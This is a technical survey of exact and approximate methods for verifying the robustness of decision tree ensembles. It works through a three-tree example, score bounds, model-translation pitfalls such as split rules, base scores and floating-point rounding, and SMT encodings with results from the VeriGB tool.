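# Robustness verification of decision tree ensembles: exact and approximate methods

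## Tree ensembles, perturbation regions and what a certificate says

Robustness verification means proving that a trained model keeps its prediction for every input in a stated neighbourhood of a given input, or finding an input there that receives a different prediction. A decision tree ensemble combines the outputs of many decision trees by summing or voting; random forests and gradient boosted trees are the common types. Practitioners use them mostly on tabular data, where each row is a record such as a loan application and each column is a feature such as income. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, single out finance as a field that relies on them.

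The output of a tree ensemble is a step function, which stays constant while a feature moves between two thresholds and can jump when the feature crosses one. A very small change to an input can therefore flip the prediction. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) measured the smallest such change for several kinds of model on one handwritten digit task. Boosted trees and random forests were the most brittle, despite competitive accuracy. Testing with random perturbations can find such failures but cannot rule them out, because a neighbourhood contains infinitely many inputs. A proof is possible because the trees sort those inputs into finitely many groups, and the output is constant within each group.

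### From an input to a leaf box

An input enters a decision tree at the root. Each internal node compares one feature with a fixed threshold and sends the input left or right, until it reaches a leaf, which stores a number. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, send an input left when the feature is less than or equal to the threshold, while Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, use a strict less-than. The two rules differ only when a feature exactly equals the threshold, but verifiers often produce such inputs.

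Because every comparison concerns a single feature, the inputs that reach a given leaf form a hyperrectangle, called the leaf box, with one interval per feature. Chen and colleagues compute the boxes from the top down, starting with the whole input space as the root's box. If a node has the interval (l, r] for feature t and splits that feature at threshold η, its left child takes (l, min(r, η)] for feature t, its right child takes (max(l, η), r], and both keep the other intervals unchanged. One depth-first pass gives the box of every leaf. The leaf boxes of one tree do not overlap and together cover the input space. Trees whose nodes test weighted combinations of features do not have box-shaped leaves, but Kantchelian and colleagues note that such trees seldom appear in ensembles.

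Random forests and boosted models differ mainly in training. A random forest trains its trees separately, each on a random part of the data, and averages their outputs or takes a vote. Boosting trains the trees one after another, each to reduce the error left by the earlier ones. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) treats both kinds of trained model as a sum of tree outputs followed by a post-processing step, which divides by the number of trees for a forest and does nothing for a boosted model. With two classes, the predicted class is the sign of the sum, so dividing by a positive number does not change the prediction. A majority vote also fits this form if each leaf stores −1 or +1.

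### A three-tree example

Take an ensemble of three trees over two features, x1 and x2, each tree with a single split:

| Tree | Test | Output if true | Output if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 ≤ 0.45 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | x1 ≤ 0.55 | −1.2 | +0.8 |
| 3 | x2 ≤ 0.58 | −0.3 | +0.4 |

For the input (0.5, 0.5), tree 1 outputs −1.0, tree 2 outputs −1.2 and tree 3 outputs −0.3, so the score is −2.5 and the model predicts the negative class.

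There are eight ways to pick one leaf from each tree. Two of them are impossible because they combine the +1.0 leaf of tree 1, which needs x1 ≤ 0.45, with the +0.8 leaf of tree 2, which needs x1 > 0.55. The other six are output configurations, the term Devos and colleagues use for a set of leaves, one from each tree, whose boxes share at least one input. The score is constant on each shared box, so six rows describe the model completely.

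| x1 | x2 | Tree outputs | Score | Distance from (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ≤ 0.45 | ≤ 0.58 | +1.0, −1.2, −0.3 | −0.5 | 0.05 |
| ≤ 0.45 | > 0.58 | +1.0, −1.2, +0.4 | +0.2 | 0.08 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | ≤ 0.58 | −1.0, −1.2, −0.3 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | > 0.58 | −1.0, −1.2, +0.4 | −1.8 | 0.08 |
| > 0.55 | ≤ 0.58 | −1.0, +0.8, −0.3 | −0.5 | 0.05 |
| > 0.55 | > 0.58 | −1.0, +0.8, +0.4 | +0.2 | 0.08 |

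Distance here means L-infinity distance, the largest change to any one feature. To get from (0.5, 0.5) into the second row, x1 must fall by 0.05 and x2 must rise by just over 0.08, so the distance is just over 0.08.

### The decision question and the radius question

The perturbation region is the set of changed inputs that a proof has to cover. The usual choice is the L-infinity ball, which contains every input x′ whose features each lie within ε of the corresponding features of x. This ball is a box, so it is easy to intersect with leaf boxes.

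Chen and colleagues state the verification problem in two forms. The decision question fixes ε: does the ball of radius ε around x contain an input with a different prediction? The radius question leaves ε open and looks for r*, the minimal adversarial perturbation:

r* = min ‖δ‖∞ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

In the three-tree example, only the two rows with score +0.2 change the prediction, and both lie at distance 0.08, so r* = 0.08. No input at exactly this distance changes the prediction, because Tree 3 changes its output only when x2 exceeds 0.58. The prediction therefore holds everywhere in the closed ball of radius 0.08, but any larger ball contains an input that changes it.

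Binary search can find r* by answering the decision question at successive radii. This works because the balls are nested, so a prediction that cannot change within radius ε cannot change within any smaller radius. The search keeps a lower end known to be safe and an upper end known to be unsafe, tests the midpoint, and replaces one end according to the answer. In the example, the interval starts as 0 to 0.2. At ε = 0.1 the prediction can change, since the input (0.45, 0.59) scores 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.4 = +0.2 and is a counterexample. This input is 0.09 from the original, so the upper end can drop to 0.09. The next midpoints are 0.045, 0.0675 and 0.07875, all safe, and after four calls r* lies between 0.07875 and 0.09. Chen and colleagues run ten steps in their experiments, which shrinks the starting interval about a thousandfold.

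Both questions concern one input at a time, so the answer for one loan applicant guarantees nothing about another. Naik and colleagues contrast this local robustness with global properties, which require searching the entire input space.

### One tree is easy

For a single tree that predicts a class at each leaf, Chen and colleagues give an exact method that needs no search. Compute the box of every leaf. For a leaf with interval (l, r] in feature t, the change that feature needs is

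- 0 if x_t already lies in the interval,
- x_t − r if x_t is above it,
- l − x_t if x_t is at or below its lower end.

The distance from x to a leaf's box is the largest change that any single feature needs to bring x into the box, and r* is the smallest such distance among leaves whose class differs from the prediction for x. Computing r* this way takes time proportional to nd for a tree with n nodes and d features. The time falls to proportional to n if the traversal carries the distance down the tree and updates it at each node only for the feature tested there, since a split changes no other feature's interval.

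Tree 1 alone predicts the negative class for (0.5, 0.5), so the method has only one leaf of the positive class to consider. That leaf's box is x1 ≤ 0.45, which is 0.05 from the point, so the exact answer for this tree is 0.05.

The same calculation solves the whole ensemble if we first merge the three trees into a single tree with six leaves. The last column of the six-row table shows the result. But the number of leaves can multiply with every tree added. Ten trees with 64 leaves each allow 64¹⁰ combinations, about 10¹⁸, before we exclude the impossible ones.

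### Why an ensemble is hard

Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the decision question for ensembles is NP-complete. It is hard because leaves chosen separately in each tree may not be reachable by the same input, so the trees cannot be solved one at a time. The proof reduces 3-SAT to this question. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each joining three literals with "or", such as "a or not b or c". The reduction builds one tree per clause, and a variable counts as true when its feature exceeds 0.5. In each tree, the only path on which the clause fails ends in a leaf worth minus the number of clauses, and all other leaves are worth +1. The sum is therefore positive exactly when every clause holds. Finding a +1 leaf in any one tree is trivial, but deciding whether a single input can reach a +1 leaf in every tree is equivalent to solving 3-SAT.

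This is a worst-case result. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that ensembles produced by ordinary training may be easy in practice. Chen and colleagues showed that, for a fixed number of features, the running time grows only polynomially with the number of trees.

### Bounding the score from above

The worst-case score at radius ε is the highest score, counted in favour of the wrong class, that any input in the region can reach. As Devos and colleagues formulate the certificate, if this maximum is below zero for an input classified as negative, no input in the region can be classified as positive. Finding the maximum exactly is hard. Approximate methods instead compute an upper bound on it, which takes less computation and gives the same certificate if the bound is below zero.

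The simplest such number ignores whether leaves fit together. For each tree, take the highest leaf whose box meets the perturbation region, and add up these values. No input can score more than that, since no input can get more out of any tree than the tree's best reachable leaf. The cost is a single pass over the leaves. On the example the sum compares with the truth as follows:

| Radius ε | Sum of each tree's highest reachable leaf | True worst-case score |
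|---|---|---|
| below 0.05 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 0.05 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| above 0.05, up to 0.08 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| above 0.08 | +2.2 | +0.2 |

At ε = 0.05 the region extends down to x1 = 0.45, so the +1.0 leaf of tree 1 becomes reachable. Tree 2 can still reach only its −1.2 leaf, because the other requires x1 above 0.55, and the sum stays negative. Just above ε = 0.05, both high leaves are reachable and the sum jumps to 1.0 + 0.8 − 0.3 = +1.5. No input attains that score, because one leaf requires x1 to be at most 0.45 and the other requires it to be above 0.55. The tree-by-tree bound therefore certifies the input only up to ε = 0.05, although the true limit is 0.08. This one impossible pair of leaves causes the entire gap, and excluding such pairs is most of the work in a tighter verifier.

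An upper bound on the score therefore yields a lower bound on r*. If the bound is negative at ε, the true worst-case score is also negative, so the prediction cannot change within ε and r* is at least ε. A positive bound is inconclusive, but a binary search that responds by trying a smaller radius still ends on a proven radius, called a certified radius. In the example, the search converges to 0.05.

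Adversarial attacks search for an input that changes the model's prediction, which gives an upper bound on r*. An input found at distance 0.09 shows that r* is at most 0.09, but a closer one may exist. The bound can be loose enough to make a model look far more robust than it is. On the webspam dataset, with features scaled to run from 0 to 1, Chen and colleagues report that an attack using only the model's predicted labels needed an average change of 0.027, while the exact average of r* was 0.00076, about 35 times smaller.

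### Robust, counterexample, undecided

A call to a verifier either proves the prediction robust at ε, returns a counterexample, or leaves the question undecided. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles*, by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, labels these outcomes Pass, Fail and Unsure. Its checker receives a set of outputs that is certain to contain everything the model can produce on the region, and possibly more. If every output in the set leads to the expected class, the answer is Pass. If none does, it is Fail. If only some do, it is Unsure, because the model may never produce the outputs that lead to another class. At ε = 0.07, the tree-by-tree sums place the example's score between −2.5 and +1.5, which covers both classes, so the checker would answer Unsure even though the input is robust.

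A verifier that runs out of time can also leave robustness undecided. Silva, a verifier by Ranzato and Zanella, accepts a time limit. According to *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021), when the limit passes, Silva outputs the set of labels it has not yet excluded. This is a proof only if one label remains.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a non-robust prediction robust. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it always determines whether a prediction is robust. The tree-by-tree sum is sound but incomplete, while enumerating all output configurations is both sound and complete but may take too much time or memory. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, require every formal method to be sound but allow a tool to give up completeness. They also caution that a tool may be sound only for calculations with real numbers.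 This applies to tree models too, because a deployed model rounds its sums in floating-point arithmetic.

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable but not that it is correct, so verified accuracy counts only inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a proof. A counterexample does not always indicate a fault. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used Chen and colleagues' tool to search around 2,200 test inputs of a published model and found 258 violations of robustness. In 35 cases, nearby training examples had different labels, so a change of prediction was to be expected. In 137 cases, all the nearby training labels agreed, which makes the change look like a fault. The other 86 had too little nearby training data to tell.

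## Translating the trained model and choosing the perturbation region

A verifier works on a copy of the model, a list of thresholds and leaf values that a translator extracts from the saved file. A certificate for this copy holds for the deployed model only if both assign the same class to every input in the perturbation region, including inputs exactly on a threshold.

### Splits, base scores and missing values

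scikit-learn, a Python machine learning library, splits with "less than or equal", as *Tricky detail when converting a random forest from scikit-learn into ONNX* documents, while XGBoost, a gradient boosting library, uses a strict less-than. The three-tree example uses "less than or equal", and its prediction for (0.5, 0.5) holds everywhere in the closed ball of radius 0.08. Suppose the deployed library applies the same thresholds with a strict test. The input (0.58, 0.58) then fails all three tests and scores −1.0 + 0.8 + 0.4 = +0.2, so the certificate at 0.08 is false. The same mistake also produces false alarms: the counterexample (0.45, 0.59) scores +0.2 under the rule of the example but −1.8 under the strict rule.

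Comparing predictions on ordinary test rows will often miss this error, since continuous feature values rarely exactly equal a threshold. Because computers store only finitely many numbers, "x < t" is equivalent to "x ≤ t′", where t′ is the largest storable number below t, so the translator can fix the error by replacing each threshold t with t′.

XGBoost also adds a constant, the base score, to the sum of the trees. Kumar (2026) warns in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* that the exported list of trees does not contain this constant. Leaving it out shifts every score by the same amount. According to XGBoost's *Intercept*, the library has estimated the constant from the training labels since version 2.0.0, unless the user sets it. For a model that outputs probabilities through a logistic function, the saved value is a probability p, which the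 translator must convert to ln(p / (1 − p)) before adding it.

A base score of 0.5 converts to 0, so omitting it does not change the score. A base score of 0.65 converts to about +0.62. If the three-tree example had that base score, its worst-case score at ε = 0.07 would be −0.5 + 0.62 = +0.12, and a verifier that ignored the constant would wrongly certify the input. The error is easy to spot because the verifier's raw score differs from the library's by the same amount on every row. Rows with their own offset, which XGBoost calls a base margin, need separate handling because the margin replaces the base score.

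A certificate over a numerical range does not cover the case where the value is missing. Each XGBoost split stores a default direction for missing values, as Augment Code, a software company, notes in its summary of the library's source code. A missing value can therefore reach a combination of leaves that no number can reach. Suppose the default is left in tree 1 and right in tree 2. A row with x1 missing and x2 = 0.5 then collects both high leaves and scores 1.0 + 0.8 − 0.3 = +1.5, although no numerical value of x1 reaches both. Also verifying a second copy of the model, in which the default branch replaces every split on that feature, covers this case.

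### Rounding

Libraries compute with 32-bit and 64-bit floating-point numbers, which carry about seven and sixteen significant digits respectively. The rounding error rarely matters for a smooth model, but in a tree a change in the eighth digit of a feature can lead to a different leaf.

*Issues when switching to float*, a tutorial for ONNX, a file format for moving trained models between programs, shows how large the effect can get. It trains a regression tree on features rounded to integers, an example designed to fail, and converts the pipeline to 32-bit arithmetic. The converted predictions differ from the originals by up to 191. When both versions scale the features in 64 bits and round them at the same point, the largest difference falls to 0.00002. ONNX's *Discrepencies with StandardScaler* explains that scaling alone can send an input down another path, because dividing by y and multiplying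 by 1/y give slightly different results.

The libraries differ in numerical precision. scikit-learn rounds each feature to 32 bits but compares it with a 64-bit threshold (*Float, double with ONNX*, 2019). LightGBM, another boosting library, also keeps 64-bit thresholds (*Lightgbm, double, discrepencies*).

Tree 2 of the example shows how rounding can make a certificate false. Taken alone, it predicts the negative class for x1 = 0.5, and in exact arithmetic this prediction holds for every x1 up to and including 0.55. But scikit-learn stores the threshold 0.55 as a 64-bit number and rounds the input x1 = 0.55 to the nearest 32-bit number, about 0.55000001, which exceeds the threshold. The input therefore goes right, scores +0.8 and receives the positive class, so the certificate at ε = 0.05 is wrong.

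One remedy is to round both ends of each feature's range to 32 bits, as the library would, and keep the library's 64-bit thresholds. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so every rounded input lies inside the rounded range. For XGBoost, Kumar casts both thresholds and features to 32 bits.

Adding up the leaf values introduces a separate error, because the result depends on the order of addition. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) proves, for deployed neural networks, that bounds computed for one order can exclude a result that another order produces. To match the libraries it supports, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's verifier, VoTE, uses 32-bit numbers and sums the outputs of all trees before dividing by the number of trees. Other software may divide each tree's output first.

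A safety margin avoids the need to match the order. *TAO* (2025), a paper on verifying neural-network computations, derives the standard bound on the rounding error of a sum. For n leaf values v₁, …, vₙ it gives

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ γ · (|v₁| + … + |vₙ|), with γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

where u = 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers. Each value passes through at most n − 1 rounded additions whatever the order, so the bound holds for any order. For 1,000 trees with leaf values no larger than 0.1 in size, it comes to about 0.006. Requiring a worst-case score below −0.006, instead of below zero, then covers the rounding in the sum. It does not cover an input that reaches the wrong leaf, which has to be dealt with at the thresholds.

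Kumar replayed every counterexample in the original XGBoost model and required the raw scores to agree exactly. This check should be routine, because a wrong split rule, a missing base score or a rounding mismatch can each produce a counterexample that the library does not reproduce. But replay catches only false counterexamples, so it misses errors that hide a real one, as in the 0.55 case above. Certified inputs therefore need a separate test, which runs the library at the corners of the certified region and at values one step either side of the thresholds inside it. A changed prediction disproves the certificate, but finding none does not prove the translation correct.

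### Choosing the region

A single ε makes sense only if the features share a scale. Chen and colleagues rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1, so that ε = 0.05 means 5% of the feature's range. Trees don't need rescaled features, because they only compare values with thresholds, so one can instead keep the original units and multiply ε by each feature's range. If income runs from 0 to 200,000, ε = 0.01 allows a change of 2,000. Adding one row with an income of 20 million increases the allowed change to 200,000, which makes the certificate much harder to obtain and not comparable with one computed without that row.

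ε can mean different things in different papers. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani define noise as lying between −ε and ε, but they describe the region their tool checks as a hypercube "with sides ε" centred on the test point, which extends only ε/2 from the point in each direction. Anyone comparing published figures should check which meaning applies to each.

The perturbation region can be any box, so ε can differ between features and an interval need not be centred on the current value. A lender might let reported income fall by 5,000 but not rise, allow a balance to vary by 2%, and hold age fixed with an interval that contains only its current value. To search for a radius with such a region, one can multiply all the widths by a common factor and run the binary search on that factor.

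Chen and colleagues use such boxes to identify unimportant features. They let one feature take any value, fix the others, and check whether the prediction can change. In the three-tree example, fixing x1 at 0.5 and freeing x2 gives a worst-case score of −1.0 − 1.2 + 0.4 = −1.8. Fixing x2 at 0.5 and freeing x1 gives −0.5. Both features are unimportant by this test, but moving both by little more than 0.08 flips the prediction, so the test doesn't show what happens when features change together.

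Ranzato and Zanella (2020), in *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, let each pixel of a handwritten digit, an integer from 0 to 255, change by at most 1. Even this small change allows up to 3⁷⁸⁴ images. Treating integer features as real numbers is sound, because the real interval contains all the allowed integers, but it can produce counterexamples with non-integer values. For example, if one tree splits at 4 and another at 4.5, the value 4.2 goes right in the first and left in the second, which no integer can do. Rounding the thresholds down to integers removes the problem.

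A perturbation radius can be too small to change a yes-or-no column. With ε = 0.3, a column equal to 1 can fall only to 0.7, which does not cross a threshold at 0.5, so the certificate covers no real change in that column, although the column appears to be part of the region. To let the column change, its interval must run from 0 to 1.

One-hot encoding turns a categorical feature such as home ownership into several 0/1 columns, here "owns", "rents" and "mortgage", exactly one of which equals 1. A box that lets all three vary also contains records with two ones or none. A robustness certificate for that box is still valid, but a counterexample may be a record that no real person could have. Checking one box per category is exact and takes three verifier calls here, or 36 if a second feature with twelve categories also varies. Some XGBoost models store a set of categories at the split instead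 of using one-hot columns, and a translator written only for thresholds will misread them.

### Why boxes, and what other constraints cost

A box-shaped perturbation region suits every verification method because each leaf's region is also a box. The intersection of two boxes is a box, and finding it takes one comparison of lower ends and one of upper ends per feature. The intersection of a Euclidean ball and a box is generally not a box. Other norms are discussed with the methods that merge trees.

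*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, by Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, describes how Veritas, the verifier by Devos and colleagues, takes boxes as intervals that include the lower end and exclude the upper end. To cover a closed ball that ends at 0.58, the user must therefore enter the next storable number above 0.58 as the upper end. Otherwise the region omits inputs such as (0.58, 0.58), the counterexample under strict splits.

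A constraint that links features, such as "the monthly payment cannot exceed monthly income", does not define a box. Verification that ignores the constraint is still sound, but it may fail to certify a robust prediction or return a counterexample that violates the constraint. Jain and colleagues enforce such constraints in a tool that accepts only boxes by adding penalty trees to the score of the class under search. For integer features, they list every combination of values that violates the constraint and add one tree for each. If the input matches that combination, the tree outputs the lowest possible class score minus the highest; otherwise it outputs zero. The class under search then cannot outscore the other classes on any input that violates the constraint.

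This construction can add many trees. Suppose two integer features each range from 0 to 99, and the second must exceed the first by exactly 3. Only 97 of the 10,000 pairs satisfy this constraint, so the construction adds 9,903 trees. A constraint over three such features has a million combinations to check. For real-valued features, the method enumerates pairs of thresholds instead of values, which takes even more computation. The growth is exponential in the number of features per constraint, so the method suits constraints that link two or three features. Within that limit, Jain and colleagues found Veritas at least ten times faster than the general solvers Z3 and Gurobi on learned policies for planning and robot control, except on the smallest problems.

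### Averages, votes and ties

Averaging the trees' class scores and counting one vote per tree can give different predictions. If three trees score the positive class 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, the average is 0.57 and the forest predicts positive, but the vote is two to one for negative. A translator that uses the wrong rule therefore verifies a different model. Ranzato and Zanella measured both rules on handwritten digits. In a forest of 50 trees of depth 5, 18.3% of test images kept their label under every allowed change when the scores were averaged, and 12.7% when the trees voted. At depth 50 the two rules gave identical figures, even with only five trees. This is probably because a leaf in a deep tree usually holds training examples of one class, so its score is close to a full vote.

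Ties are another source of disagreement. Ranzato and Zanella show an image of a digit that a forest of 100 trees correctly classifies as 7. Their verifier, Silva, found a version with pixel changes of at most 1 for which the forest scores 2 and 7 equally. Silva returns all top-scoring labels, here 2 and 7, and counts the original image as not robust. Software that returns the first of several equal scores would answer 2, but it would still answer 7 in a tie between 7 and 9. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani consider only classifiers that assign exactly one class to each input. With two classes, a tie is a score of exactly zero, which counts as a failure if the worst-case score must be strictly below zero.

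Differences of this kind may affect published figures. When Ranzato and Zanella repeated VoTE's experiments with Silva, the shares of robust images differed by up to 3.6 percentage points, and they could not say why. The comparison cannot isolate the cause because the two tools ran on separately trained forests, as the accuracies show.

### More than two classes

A boosted model with C classes usually has a separate group of K trees for each class and predicts the class with the highest sum. Chen and colleagues reduce the verification of such a model to binary problems, one for each rival class. To check whether a rival c′ can overtake the predicted class c, they flip the sign of every leaf in the K trees of c and combine these with the K trees of c′ into one ensemble. Its score is the sum for c′ minus the sum for c. If the highest score in the perturbation region is below zero, c′ cannot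 overtake c there.

Suppose the sums for classes A, B and C are 2.0, 1.2 and 0.5. At the original input, the ensemble for B against A outputs −0.8 and the one for C against A outputs −1.5. The prediction is robust if both outputs stay negative throughout the region. The radius for the whole model is the smallest radius over all rivals, and the smallest of several certified radii is also certified. A ten-class model with 20 trees per class requires nine verification problems of 40 trees each. A counterexample for any one rival shows that the prediction is not robust, so the remaining rivals need not be checked.

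It is easy to get the sign wrong. Chen and colleagues' text flips the sign of the rival class's trees, which would make the score of a correctly classified input start above zero, although they state that it starts below. Evaluating the combined ensemble at the original input is a quick check, because the result must be negative.

In a random forest, each leaf usually stores a score for every class, so the subtraction can be done inside the leaf and K trees suffice. This also tightens the tree-by-tree bound, which could otherwise use different leaves of the same tree for the rival and the predicted class. Some search methods handle all rivals in a single run instead.

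### Discarding leaves outside the region

Once the region is fixed, the verifier can discard any leaf whose box does not overlap it. For a feature with leaf interval (l, r] and region interval [a, b], the two overlap when l < b and a ≤ r. The verifier keeps a leaf if the intervals overlap for every feature. Discarding the others is safe because no input in the region can reach them. In practice the verifier walks down each tree and visits both children of a node only if the region extends to both sides of the node's threshold.

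For the input (0.5, 0.5), the three-tree example gives:

| ε | Range of each feature | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Combinations left | Of these, possible | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.46 to 0.54 | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.3 | 1 | 1 | −2.5 |
| 0.07 | 0.43 to 0.57 | +1.0, −1.0 | −1.2, +0.8 | −0.3 | 4 | 3 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 to 0.60 | +1.0, −1.0 | −1.2, +0.8 | −0.3, +0.4 | 8 | 6 | +0.2 |

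At ε = 0.04 one leaf per tree survives, so the score is constant and the input is certified without any search. At ε = 0.07 tree 3 reduces to the constant −0.3, leaving two trees and four leaf combinations. Pruning cannot remove the impossible pair because each of its leaves intersects the region on its own. At ε = 0.1 every leaf survives, so pruning does not help.

Leaves that do not intersect a ball also do not intersect any smaller ball with the same center, so a binary search can start each smaller radius from the leaves that intersect a larger one. Discarding leaves can greatly reduce the number of combinations in larger models. For example, if the region intersects only three leaves in each of ten 64-leaf trees, 59,049 of the 64¹⁰ combinations remain.

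## Exact verification with SMT and integer-programming solvers

At ε = 0.07, four leaf combinations of the three-tree example remain after pruning, and the only one with a positive score is impossible. A general-purpose solver can work this out without a tree-specific algorithm. The verifier encodes the model, the perturbation region and a change of prediction as one set of constraints, and the solver either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist.

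### What an SMT solver decides

A Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solver decides whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) does the same for formulas that also contain statements from another theory, such as arithmetic. Tree ensembles need only linear equations and inequalities over the real numbers. For example, the formula (x ≤ 0.45) ∧ (x > 0.55 ∨ y > 2), where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or", is satisfiable because x = 0 and y = 3 make it true. Adding the condition y ≤ 2 makes it unsatisfiable.

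In most SMT solvers, a SAT search chooses which comparisons hold, and an arithmetic procedure checks whether any real numbers satisfy those choices. If none do, the solver adds a clause that excludes the conflicting comparisons and continues. For linear real arithmetic, this process always ends with an answer, as Kumar points out, so an SMT verifier is complete.

### Writing the ensemble as a formula

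Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models*, present VeriGB, a tool that translates a boosted model into a formula for the SMT solver Z3. The translation starts from the leaves:

1. A leaf becomes the conjunction ("and") of all conditions on its path from the root, plus an equation that sets the tree's output to the leaf's weight.
2. A tree becomes the disjunction ("or") of its leaves. Only one of them can be true for a given input, because any two paths contradict each other at the node where they part.
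3. The ensemble becomes the conjunction of its trees, plus an equation for the sum of their outputs.
4. The property enters in negated form. Robustness is a claim about every input in the region, whereas a solver looks for a single assignment, so the formula has to describe a failure.

If the whole formula is satisfiable, the feature values the solver returns are a counterexample. If it is unsatisfiable, the prediction is robust. The three-tree example, for the input (0.5, 0.5), becomes the conjunction of these parts:

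| Part | Formula |
|---|---|
| Tree 1 | (x1 ≤ 0.45 ∧ w1 = 1.0) ∨ (x1 > 0.45 ∧ w1 = −1.0) |
| Tree 2 | (x1 ≤ 0.55 ∧ w2 = −1.2) ∨ (x1 > 0.55 ∧ w2 = 0.8) |
| Tree 3 | (x2 ≤ 0.58 ∧ w3 = −0.3) ∨ (x2 > 0.58 ∧ w3 = 0.4) |
| Sum | s = w1 + w2 + w3 |
| Region | 0.5 − ε ≤ x1 ≤ 0.5 + ε and 0.5 − ε ≤ x2 ≤ 0.5 + ε |
| Negated property | s ≥ 0 |

At ε = 0.07, x2 cannot exceed 0.57, so w3 = −0.3. The last line then requires w1 + w2 ≥ 0.3, and only the pair of leaves w1 = 1.0 and w2 = 0.8 satisfies this. That pair requires both x1 ≤ 0.45 and x1 > 0.55, which is impossible, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the input is certified.

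At ε = 0.1, x2 can reach 0.6, so w3 can be 0.4 and w1 + w2 only needs to be at least −0.4. The leaves 1.0 and −1.2 sum to −0.2, so the formula is satisfiable. The solver may return any satisfying point, such as (0.40, 0.60) at distance 0.1, even though closer counterexamples exist. The result only shows that a counterexample exists within ε, so finding r* still requires a binary search over ε.

VeriGB also constrains integer features to integer values. For a classifier, it checks whether another class can score strictly higher than the predicted one, so a tie counts as robust, unlike in Silva.

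### Equivalent encodings and their speed

The path-by-path encoding repeats the root's condition in every leaf. Nesting avoids this. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances*, encode a node as "the condition holds and the left subtree's formula is true, or the condition fails and the right subtree's formula is true". Kumar uses the if-then-else term that SMT solvers provide, which turns the whole running example into one equation:

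s = If(x1 ≤ 0.45, 1.0, −1.0) + If(x1 ≤ 0.55, −1.2, 0.8) + If(x2 ≤ 0.58, −0.3, 0.4)

The if-then-else version saves more comparisons as trees get deeper. A full tree of depth 10 has 1,024 leaves with ten conditions each, so the path-by-path formula contains 10,240 comparisons, while the if-then-else version contains 1,023.

*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) uses a third encoding, with one Boolean variable for each pair of feature and threshold. Each path becomes an implication: if the variables on the path have the required values, the tree outputs the weight of that path's leaf. When many trees test the same feature against the same threshold, the solver has to decide that comparison only once.

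Formula length is at best a rough guide to solving speed, because solvers simplify a formula before searching. How early the solver detects a contradiction probably matters more. In the running example, a SAT search could choose x1 ≤ 0.45 for tree 1 and x1 > 0.55 for tree 2, and learn only from the arithmetic procedure that they conflict. Adding a clause that x1 ≤ 0.45 implies x1 ≤ 0.55 lets the search exclude the pair without that procedure. Contradictions involving the sum of leaf values are harder to detect early, because the sum depends on every tree. Choosing leaves in a few trees rarely settles the sign of the score, so for many combinations the solver may have to choose leaves in many more trees before it can reject them. The three encodings cannot be ranked by published solving times, which come from different models and questions. Devos and colleagues attribute solving time mainly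 to the number of leaves, which pruning can reduce but an encoding cannot change.

### VeriGB on house prices, digits and traffic signs

VeriGB discards unreachable leaves while it builds the formula, without calling the solver. For the L1 norm, it adds up the input changes required by the path to each leaf and discards the leaf if the total exceeds ε.

For classifiers, the tool checks each rival class in its own thread, and the first thread to find a counterexample stops the others. A model for 43 kinds of traffic sign therefore needs 42 threads. Einziger and colleagues ran the tool on a 36-core virtual machine with a limit of 10 minutes per input.

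The house-price test used regression models, which count as robust if the output moves by no more than a set amount. The data covered about 22,000 sales in King County, Washington, with 19 features. For 200 random houses, the tool checked whether changing six floor-area features by up to 160 square feet could move the predicted price by $100,000. It reached an answer within the time limit for every house on models with fewer than 500 trees, but timed out on 16% of the houses with 500 trees. Models with more or deeper trees were less robust, although all the models fitted the data about equally well.

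The image tests used 20 training images per class and allowed each pixel value, from 0 to 255, to change by 1, 3 or 5. On traffic signs only 1% of the images timed out even for large models, and between 78% and 88% were robust. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the larger models defeated the solver. These are results at ε = 1:

| Depth | Trees | Accuracy | Proved robust | Refuted | Undecided | Robust share lies between |
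|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 94.4% | 39.5% | 60% | 0.5% | 39.5% and 40% |
| 8 | 100 | 97.0% | 29% | 29.5% | 41.5% | 29% and 70.5% |
| 10 | 20 | 95.6% | 39.5% | 60.5% | 0% | 39.5% exactly |
| 10 | 50 | 96.7% | 53% | 38.5% | 8.5% | 53% and 61.5% |
| 10 | 100 | 97.3% | 15% | 25% | 60% | 15% and 75% |

The last column adds the undecided images to the proved ones, since any undecided image might be robust. The proved share is more than twice as high for the 100-tree model of depth 3 as for the one of depth 10. But 60% of the images are undecided for the deeper model, so it could be almost twice as robust as the shallow one. The figures count unchanged predictions even when they are wrong, so they are not verified accuracy.

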